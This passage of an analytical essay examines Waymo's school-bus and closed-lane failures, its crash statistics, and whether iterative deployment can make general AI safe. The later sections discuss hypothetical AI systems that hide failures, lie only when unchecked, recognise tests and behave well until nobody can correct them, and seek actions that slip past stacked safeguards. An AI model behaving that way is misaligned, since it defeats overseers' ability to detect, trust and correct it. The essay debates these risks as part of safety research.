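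| Subject | What regulators have stated | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix | Whether the fix was adequate, and what caused the later incidents |
| Austin, January 12 | A remote agent gave the wrong answer before the car moved (preliminary) | The probable cause |
| Closed freeway lanes | Repeated entries made driverless freeway operation an imminent hazard | The technical cause, and what repair would satisfy the DMV |
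| Interstate 280 | A car tried to pass a police traffic break | What the software detected and why it chose to pass |

The DMV's decision is a finding about danger, so it would be justified whether the cars had failed to see the cones or had seen them and driven through them anyway.

### Five possible explanations

Missed detection best fits the Phoenix case, where Waymo says its cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs. An engineer could test this with the same replay as for the hidden stop sign, adding the closure signs by hand and checking whether the car takes another route. Missed detection fits the school-bus fault poorly, because those cars had already stopped or slowed for the bus.

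A car can also detect every object in a scene without understanding what the objects mean together. Cones are fairly easy to see, but a driver has to work out which lane they close. In a traffic break, no single police car blocks the road, and a driver has to infer the instruction to stay back from how the police are driving. Waymo's second November recall may involve a similar weakness. If a car stops treating an officer's signal as binding when a passing truck hides the officer, it has lost track of an instruction it had read correctly. The log would show that the software detected the cones but still marked the lane beyond them as open, or that it dropped the signal when the officer was hidden. If the engineer corrected only that entry and the car then behaved properly, the fault was in its understanding of the scene.

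Some rules may have been too narrow. According to Waymo's report, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Public accounts of the traffic break on Interstate 280 do not mention roadworks, so that improvement may not have applied. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar gap in an earlier recall. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross.

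The validation layer, which checks paths against traffic law, also let the cars pass the school buses, so either its rules had a gap or it relied on the same mistaken judgement. An engineer could test for a narrow rule by changing the scene in small steps, such as rotating the bus or moving the cones apart. A narrow rule would probably make the behaviour change abruptly at one point, while weak detection would make it gradually less reliable.

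The evidence is clearest for human error in remote assistance, but it covers only one incident. On January 12 the car stopped on its own and moved only after it received the remote agent's answer. Investigators could test this explanation by replaying the scene with the answer changed to "Yes". They would also want to know whether the stop arms were visible in the video the agent saw. Several human drivers had just gone past the bus, which may have made it look as though the signals were off.

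Still, the agent's mistake doesn't fully explain why the car moved. The car's cameras presumably captured the bus throughout, but Waymo's design let one wrong answer override whatever had made the car stop. Cruise's software made a similar mistake when it moved a car based on one uncertain inference. Waymo could ask a second agent, or keep the car still whenever an agent's answer conflicts with what the car detects. Such errors may matter more in future because Waymo's June remedy also gave remote staff a larger role when a car enters a freeway construction zone.

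In alignment terms, the January 12 incident was almost the opposite of pursuing a wrong goal. The car's system was uncertain and sent a query to a human before acting. Christiano's ideal assistant would also have asked, and would also have drawn the wrong conclusion if its employer had misinformed it, though a good assistant might have asked again on seeing the extended stop arm.

The last possible explanation is that the software learned to give more weight to continuing the trip than to obeying a rule it recognises. This is worth testing because Waymo has made its cars more assertive. Waymo does describe wrong priorities in its filings, but it doesn't mention saving time. In the school-bus fault, the software put keeping out of a priority vehicle's way above waiting. In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo said that in the May freeway incidents the software put avoiding other hazards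 ahead of staying out of the roadworks, failed to recognise the roadworks, or did both. Where priorities were to blame, one safety or courtesy rule overrode another. Waymo also doesn't say in the filings whether engineers wrote these priorities by hand or the software learned them in training.

The attempt to pass the police on Interstate 280 looks most like a car putting progress ahead of compliance, but the software may instead have misclassified the police as slow or erratic drivers and tried to pass them for safety. An engineer could test this by first confirming from the log that the software had recognised the traffic break, then rerunning the scene with a lower penalty for delay and everything else unchanged. If the car then stayed behind the police, it had been trading compliance for progress.

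### A fault with two sufficient repairs

The test used for the stop sign looks for the one change that corrects the car's behavior. The school-bus fault is hard to classify this way because either of two changes would have worked. The first was to restore the old method of prediction. The cars had the same priorities before the August software release, and Waymo says the fault appeared only with that release, so restoring the old method should have fixed it, which suggests a competence failure. The second was to change the priorities, as Waymo did, which suggests a misspecified objective.

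Both descriptions are right. The ranking was already wrong, because the law does not let a driver pass a stopped school bus just to make room for it. But the ranking seems to have done no noticeable harm until the new predictions began to trigger it. Better forecasts would have hidden the bad ranking again, but it would still have mattered whenever a car really was blocking a priority vehicle. If that vehicle were an ambulance, the right action isn't obvious, so somebody at Waymo would have to decide what the car should do.

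This is stronger evidence of a wrong objective than anything in the towed-truck case. It's a fairly mild case, though, because Waymo's engineers found the ranking within weeks, described it in a sentence and replaced it.

### Does surviving a repair count against the competence view?

The school-bus violations had more than one cause, so fixing one could not prevent them all. Waymo's November 2025 update changed how a car prioritizes between waiting and clearing the way, but it could not have prevented an agent in Michigan from giving a wrong answer in January. The update could have worked as Waymo intended and still left violations for NHTSA to count. Their recurrence therefore does not prove that they had a deeper cause, such as a goal that the update did not change.

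If a violation continues after a fix, the engineers most likely missed a cause, corrected the problem only in the situations they had tested, or introduced a new fault. Continued violations don't suggest a wrong objective any more than a bad forecast, because engineers can replace a bad weight in a cost function just as easily.

The freeway record looks worse for Waymo, because the June update was supposed to make the cars better at recognizing construction zones and prioritizing them over other hazards, yet they were entering closed lanes again by October. New equipment may be part of the reason. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth. Wilkins also reports that the November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway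 lanes", which sounds more like keeping the cars away from closures than teaching them to handle one. Three cars entered coned-off lanes three days after that update.

School buses and roadworks are ordinary features of American roads, and learner drivers have to know the rules for both. It is therefore only partly convincing to blame Waymo's failures on unusual situations, even if software will never handle all of them. The layout does vary, since a bus may be seen from a side street or cones may seem to leave a gap. A car may handle a thousand closures correctly and fail at the next because of its layout. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed without trouble, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

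The dates support the idea that particular layouts were to blame. Waymo's two filings describe 24 entries into closed lanes, and if the US 101 cars are among them, at least 18 happened on four days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so seven entries on one day may be one failure repeated seven times. If so, the first car's mistake did not stop the others from repeating it.

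We can learn more about Waymo's testing from the fact that the failures continued after the fixes. The company reports that the school-bus update passed validation before release, and it returned to freeways in June only after updating the software. Either the tests had an ordinary gap and left out situations that the cars later met, or the cars learned to rely on some feature that the test scenes had in common. The second would be goal misgeneralisation, as in the earlier example of the car that stopped only at junctions with a painted line.

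Engineers could tell these explanations apart by building new scenes that keep the closure or the bus but change everything that should be irrelevant, such as the spacing of the cones or the time of day. If a car detected the closure but drove through it only when one such feature changed, it had probably learned to rely on that feature. Logs from many incidents would be stronger evidence against the competence view if they showed that the cars recognized the scene and forecast events correctly, but the planner kept rejecting a safe, lawful alternative. No public document shows this, and the logs that could rule it out are unpublished. However, NHTSA can demand information from Waymo, and its query is supposed to determine what caused the incidents after the fix.

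## What does Waymo's safety record show?

Investigations and recalls focus on trips that went wrong, so they can't show how often a Waymo crashes compared with a human driver. To work that out, we need to know how many crashes Waymo's cars have had, how far they have driven, and how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### The latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The company released the figures in late September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), and they were still the latest at the start of December. Waymo compares its cars with human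 drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

At these rates, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, while Waymo's cars had three. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

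The results have stayed steady as the service has grown. In June, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% in the same three outcomes over 220 million miles. Kusano and other Waymo researchers published an earlier study, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

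### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's own crashes come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. The two sets of data don't match, so Waymo makes several adjustments:

- It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.
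- It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police.
- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100.

Correcting the human benchmark for unreported crashes moderately increases Waymo's estimated reduction. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. People probably fail to report some of those too, so those comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's reduction.

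Waymo also can't adjust for higher crash rates late at night, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow. The 82% leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. California barred the cars from freeways in November after they kept entering closed lanes.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, assessed Waymo's record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. Of 736 crashes from several companies, 159 met this standard or might have. Waymo's driverless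 cars were involved in 64 of those 159 crashes and drove about 50 million miles.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

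In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the federal data aren't good enough for monitoring a large expansion. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for such a study, so the result doesn't apply to its competitors.

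The 35% reduction in San Francisco seems to conflict with Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes there. This is partly because the 35% includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures give a 76% reduction. The two human benchmarks also differ greatly. The institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and is not adjusted for unreported crashes or for the streets where Waymo drives most. The table below compares Waymo's injury crash rate through June 2026 with both benchmarks.

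| City | Waymo's rate per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS's human rate | Reduction, Waymo's benchmark | Reduction, IIHS's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 71% | 59% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 | 90% | 48% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 | 65% | 51% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 | 84% | 64% |

The last column is a rough calculation, since the two sources cover different periods. It is also biased against Waymo, which reports minor injuries that many people would not. Waymo still does much better in every city. Its cars therefore very likely have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, but how many fewer depends heavily on the benchmark.

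### Empty cars and average drivers

In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Of those 31 crashes, 25 only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo was occupied. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

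Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes are also down 82%, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

Empty miles matter more if we compare a Waymo trip with someone driving their own car. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below Waymo's human benchmark instead of 82%. This adjustment would be unfair in a comparison with taxis, because human taxi drivers also drive empty between customers.

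The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but not with how well they could drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody publishes how many miles such people drive in each city.

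### Crashes that other drivers caused

In July 2026 a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian suffered a serious injury. Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this would count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo if the police grade the injury as serious in their report.

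Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault because fault is a legal question. The human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so dropping only Waymo's blameless crashes would be misleading. A careful driver can also sometimes avoid a crash that would have been somebody else's fault, and counting every crash gives Waymo credit for doing so.

People who have read the crash reports mostly blame the other driver. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Two articles in the newsletter Understanding AI review the most serious crashes. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covers 45 crashes and finds that the clearest case of Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, when a front wheel came off in Austin. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025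 and March 2026 and concludes that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. These reviews rely largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

The pattern of crashes supports them, however. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. A driver can do much more to avoid hitting the car ahead than to avoid being hit from behind. In the institute's study, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% figure is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference. But if Waymos often braked for no good reason, we would expect other drivers to rear-end them more often than they rear-end human drivers, and there is no sign of that.

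### Is there enough mileage to measure deaths?

Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths because they are too rare, and the company accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Some commentators have made stronger claims than the data support. Zipper (2026), a critic of such claims, quotes *The Economist*'s conclusion that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives".

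Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* argued that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than the average human driver, taking the human rate as one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Koopman estimated that this would take about 20 years at the 50,000 rides a week Waymo was then giving. Waymo now gives about ten times as many rides, so by the same calculation it would take about two years. But in 2026 Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out".

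The figure of 300 million comes from a standard calculation. Suppose that fatal crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in N miles is

e^(−rN).

The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is

r = 3/N.

With no fatal crashes in 300 million miles, the upper bound is therefore one per 100 million miles.

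The right human rate for comparison is higher than Koopman's round figure. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. They excluded freeways, which are safer per mile, and counted every vehicle in a crash, as Waymo's figures do. The table shows what we could conclude from a record with no fatal crashes when compared with this rate.

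| Miles without a fatal crash | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 6.0 | Nearly three times as high |
| 136 million | 2.2 | Equal |
| 271 million | 1.1 | Half |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | About one-seventh |

The institute's study covered 50 million miles without a fatal crash, but that was too few miles to show that Waymo's cars were as safe as human drivers at avoiding fatal crashes. At 271 million miles, a record without deaths would have been more than enough to show this, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes since the study.

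In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. A 27-year-old man died. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind in Tempe, Arizona, after the Waymo slowed to turn into a parking lot and gave way to a pedestrian at the entrance, according to Waymo's account to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist died. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that the Waymo was empty and that the driver of another car involved in the crash fled before police caught up.

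With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the upper bound over 271.3 million miles rises from 1.1 to 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 2.2. Waymo's observed rate is 0.7, a third of the human rate, but the evidence falls slightly short of the usual 95% confidence standard. Drivers with the human rate would have had about six fatal crashes over these miles on average, and two or fewer about 6% of the time by luck.

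Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault. Counting only fatal crashes that a Waymo caused would bring back the bound of 1.1, but the human rate would then also have to exclude drivers who didn't cause the crash. If, hypothetically, they made up half the total, the human rate would fall to 1.1 as well, and the comparison would again be inconclusive. The two fatal crashes are probably also two of Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or worse, because the company's city figures imply one such crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

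A third death came after the period these figures cover. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash will count as a fatal crash involving a Waymo even though another car hit the man first.

These calculations also assume that the rate stays constant, which Koopman calls a wildly favourable assumption because a software update can introduce a new defect. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared this way. Waymo pools the mileage from all its software versions because each version has too little on its own. The human rate is uncertain too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives mostly on slow streets, where crashes are less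 often fatal, the comparable human rate is lower than 2.2 and Waymo needs more miles to demonstrate its safety.

Waymo offers indirect evidence that its cars would prevent deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. If the simulation is realistic, this makes a lower death rate more likely.

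### What crash rates leave out

These crash figures don't count a Waymo that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance, although the delay may harm a patient. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. For example, it leaves out a collision between two other drivers trying to avoid aEobotaxi that stopped in a bad place, even if Waymo had to report the collision to NHTSA. Police data also omit vehicles that were involved in a crash without being touched, so the comparison is consistent, but it misses some of the harm caused by both Waymos and human drivers.

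Koopman sees a tension between a possible overall gain in safety and specific unsafe behaviour, such as endangering schoolchildren. A fleet may prevent hundreds of injuries by never driving drunk and still have a fault that no competent human driver would have.

Crash rates also omit the trips a company declines. Waymo suspended service in San Antonio after floodwater swept away one of its cars, and its driverless cars have been off the freeways since November. Those were sensible decisions, but avoiding difficult miles helps keep a company's crash rate low. Competence at driving includes getting people where they want to go, across the range of roads and weather that a human driver would accept.

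Waymo's cars clearly do much more than sit parked, having completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard. A fuller measure of their competence would include the share of trips they finish without help, the delays they cause, and the places and conditions in which the company won't operate. It would also have to separate the software's performance from that of the remote staff who advise it, since both affect the crash record.

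Even a complete record of this kind would measure only outcomes, in the conditions where the cars drove. Two fleets could have the same low crash rate but different faults. One might have a cost function that undervalues stopping at stop signs, but predict cross traffic so well that it almost never hits anyone. The other might give stopping its proper weight but occasionally fail to detect a sign. Investigators could tell the fleets apart only from the cars' logs and tests in simulation, not from the crash figures.

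## Would the methods that made robotaxis safer work on a system with different goals?

Waymo reached its low crash rate gradually. It opened service in a few places, studied what its cars did wrong, and corrected the software before each expansion. This approach is called iterative deployment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows the same principle with systems much more general than a car. Waymo's success is a reason to trust the method for those systems only if the conditions that made it work for cars also hold for them.

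### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from March 2025, argues that developers learn how to make the next AI system safe by watching how the current one behaves in real use. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could only practise for such a jump, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, which would let developers learn from each one and give society time to adapt. OpenAI adds that it may limit a future model to trusted users or secure settings if the risks outweigh the benefits.

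The statement doesn't mention Waymo and brings up autonomous vehicles only as a field that uses several layers of safeguards. Others cite Waymo directly. In an interview with Stanford (2025), Mykel Kochenderfer, an engineer there, recommended rigorous simulation followed by a limited deployment, as Waymo had done. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast Waymo's conservative deployment with the more aggressive approaches of Cruise, Tesla and Uber. They think Waymo's caution helped it succeed commercially. An Advisor Perspectives column, *Slow Steady Waymo Winning Self Driving Race* (January 2024), recommends the same caution to companies rushing ahead with AI.

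These writers praise Waymo for holding back, so its history supports slow, restricted release. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand on the one before. By contrast, AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that commercial aviation also took decades to reach its present rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and warns that AI is advancing faster than human institutions can adapt.

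Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the statement's burden of proof, which he thought tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). California instead requires Waymo to prove that its cars can handle construction zones before they return to the freeways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the statement strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them.

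### Five steps and their assumptions

Waymo calls its own cycle a "data flywheel". Waymo starts each round from complaints by riders and local people as well as from driving that the Critic flags, then retrains its models and checks the result in simulation and in a safety review. Any such cycle has five steps, and each depends on an assumption:

| Step | Assumption | Robotaxi | Capable system with aims its developer did not intend |
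|---|---|---|---|
| A failure occurs | The damage is limited | Holds | False if the system can do something irreversible |
| The developer notices it | Failures are visible | Mostly holds | False if the system can hide them |
| Engineers compare it with the truth | Somebody can establish what the system should have done | Mostly holds | Doubtful for work that people cannot check |
| Engineers repair it | The repair changes the cause, not only the symptom | Sometimes false, but the fault tends to reappear | May only teach the system to avoid detection |
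| Engineers test the repair | Behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use | Roughly holds | False if the system can recognise a test |

### Is the damage limited?

A crash happens in one place, and the company can take its cars off the road before the next one. The damage is limited, though it can still be terrible, as Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe was. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he writes that the worst case in car testing is usually a handful of accidents, followed by a recall and a new design.

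Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that a failure on the first really dangerous try with advanced AI would be fatal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, makes a similar point in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*. Some of his former colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. They could test it against heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. Byrnes thinks a comparable moment will come when AGI first has an opportunity to entrench its power irreversibly.

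Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system such an opportunity until it had proved reliable in less important work. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the request literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its makers would then shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important work.

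This is a good reply to fears about a system that misunderstands its instructions, because such a system would fail early and openly. It is a weaker reply to fears about a system that understands what its makers want but has a reason to behave well until it is more powerful. The disagreement is mainly about whether the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If they do, developers will have many chances to learn before any failure is catastrophic. Some researchers at AI companies expect this, but admit that developers could waste those chances by explaining away every warning.

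OpenAI also hopes to limit damage by stacking safeguards, so that a serious incident can happen only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same action one time in a thousand. If they tend to miss the same actions, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Waymo's validation layer let its cars pass stopped school buses, so layers can fail together by accident. A system trying to get around its safeguards would look for actions that all of them miss.

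### Are the failures visible?

Many robotaxi failures are obvious. A collision leaves damage, and the car's sensors record it. Other failures are discovered only because someone outside the company complains, as when schools in Austin documented the school-bus violations, but the cars do nothing to conceal them.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that harm is harder to trace in some industries than in others, even when no system is hiding anything. After a car crash, people can usually establish whether the product was to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media.

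The problem is worse if a system conceals its behavior. Karnofsky compares this to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career. Karnofsky imagines that developers change how they train an AI system and afterwards catch it deceiving people less often. They would see the same improvement whether the new training had made the system more honest, made it a better liar, or taught it to lie only when nobody would find out.

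Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an ordinary engineering problem. Developers already test for it, better AI will help them detect it, and they can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour. Looking inside matters because behaviour alone may not reveal deception, just as Armstrong's race results alone could not show anti-doping officials that he was cheating. Karnofsky agrees that research into a system's inner workings could help, and he thinks they would be much harder to disguise than its behaviour. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether detection will keep up with AI's ability to deceive.

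### Does anyone know the right answer?

After the Cruise dragging, Exponent could measure where the woman had been lying and compare that with where the software had placed her. Engineers can do the same for most crashes, because what happened on the street is a matter of fact and several sensors recorded it. It is harder to say what the car should have done when rules conflict, as when a delivery truck blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. Even then, the car has few options, and people can understand all of them.

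Byrnes argues that high-reliability engineering depends on knowing in advance what the system should do. A bridge designer knows that the bridge must not fall down, or sway more than a certain amount under a given load. An AI might instead start and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do about cloud computing, because the business did not exist yet. Such an AI would be valuable because nobody could specify its decisions in advance, and for the same reason they would be hard to mark right or wrong.

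Byrnes argues that specifying what an AI must not do isn't enough, even with the law already doing much of this, because nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to be sure that one will obey even "don't break the law" in untested situations. He concludes that engineers would have to specify and test the system's motives instead of its individual actions, and he admits he doesn't know how to do this.

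### Does the repair reach the cause?

Waymo has sometimes fixed a symptom rather than the cause, as when it added road edges around utility poles to its map. But when a robotaxi fix misses the cause, the fault tends to reappear where engineers can see it, as it did with the closed freeway lanes, and they can try again.

Suppose instead that a developer penalises an AI system whenever a reviewer catches it making a false report. The system can avoid the penalty by reporting honestly, or by reporting falsely only when the reviewer can't check. Both habits score equally well in training, so the penalty alone can't assure the developer that the system has learned to be honest. If it has learned the other habit, the remaining false reports would be harder to detect, and the developer would have fewer known failures to correct in the next round.

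### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

Tests can mislead without any deception. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly relying on doctors having already suspected the condition it was supposed to predict.

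Robotaxi tests have similar weaknesses. Kochenderfer warns that an unrealistic simulation can make a system look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. Byrnes gives the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and almost useless in cold rain. Robotaxi companies can avoid much of this problem by testing on the streets where they will operate. Waymo says driving without a human on board reveals situations that may not show up in simulations or with a safety driver.

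A system that can recognise a test poses a different problem, because making the test more realistic helps only if it fools the system. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, but people had programmed them to do so. Karnofsky worries about a system that would work this out on its own and behave well for as long as people had the power to modify it. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned what two of his daughters were like only after giving them his kingdom. The developer most needs to know how the system will act once nobody can correct it, and no safe test can reproduce that situation.

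### Unable or unwilling?

In December 2022 Christiano and Casper discussed whether research on such hidden failures would also help self-driving cars. In his post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, which did not mention cars, Christiano argued that people shouldn't confuse the technical problem of alignment with companies' decisions about how inoffensive to make their chatbots. He feared that anger at those decisions could turn into a backlash against alignment itself.

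The response, which MIT researcher Casper called "a reply but not an objection", put self-driving cars first on a list of present-day problems that deserve more attention from people worried about AI catastrophe. Making the cars safe would require better methods for robustness, reliability and anomaly detection, and Casper expected that researchers could later adapt those methods for more dangerous systems. Casper also thought that working on such problems was worthwhile in itself and would win the field allies.

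Christiano agreed with most of this but did not want people to judge his own work by its usefulness for cars. His research group was studying how to detect anomalies inside AI systems. If readers thought he meant the kind of anomaly detection that prevents car crashes, many of his technical choices would look very strange. Casper was surprised, and asked why a tool that worked on a superintelligent system might be no use in a car.

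Christiano named two problems that his group was trying to solve:

- An AI might understand the world very differently from people and answer questions by working out what a human would say instead of what is true. Its answers could then become unreliable once it was able to fool people permanently. Christiano thought this very unlikely to be serious for cars, because engineers can find out the true answers to the questions that matter, and a car probably won't think about physical objects in such an alien way.
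- An AI might understand that it is being evaluated and behave differently when it believes it is free to act. He thought it much less clear that realistic car failures would involve anything like this.

He added that cars have far more pressing problems, and that anyone who wanted to make them reliable should find out which failures matter most and work on those directly. He made an exception for adversarial testing and training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. He thought this could plausibly improve ordinary reliability and might also help with future systems.

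Casper was not persuaded, because any misaligned model has a bug, in the sense that some inputs will make it do something bad. Casper struggled to think of a tool that could find insidious bugs but not ordinary ones.

Another commenter gave the example of lie detection, which checks whether a model's statements match the information it has. Such a tool would do little for a self-driving car. Self-driving cars crash because some of the systems they have learned aren't robust enough, not because they could drive perfectly safely "but choose not to".

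Casper answered that the lie-detection method was a form of contrastive probing, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, such as a statement and its opposite. Researchers could use the same technique to look for other things. The commenter replied that further research would help with cars if it improved probing in general, but might not if it only improved the recognition of truthfulness. Casper accepted the distinction.

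"Unable, not unwilling" describes the Cruise dragging and the towed truck well, but it doesn't fit every robotaxi case. A Tesla that rolled through a stop sign could have stopped, and so could the Waymos that drove past school buses to keep out of their way. Even so, those cars were following priorities that engineers could find and change, and they behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching, so neither case required a tool that could detect concealment.

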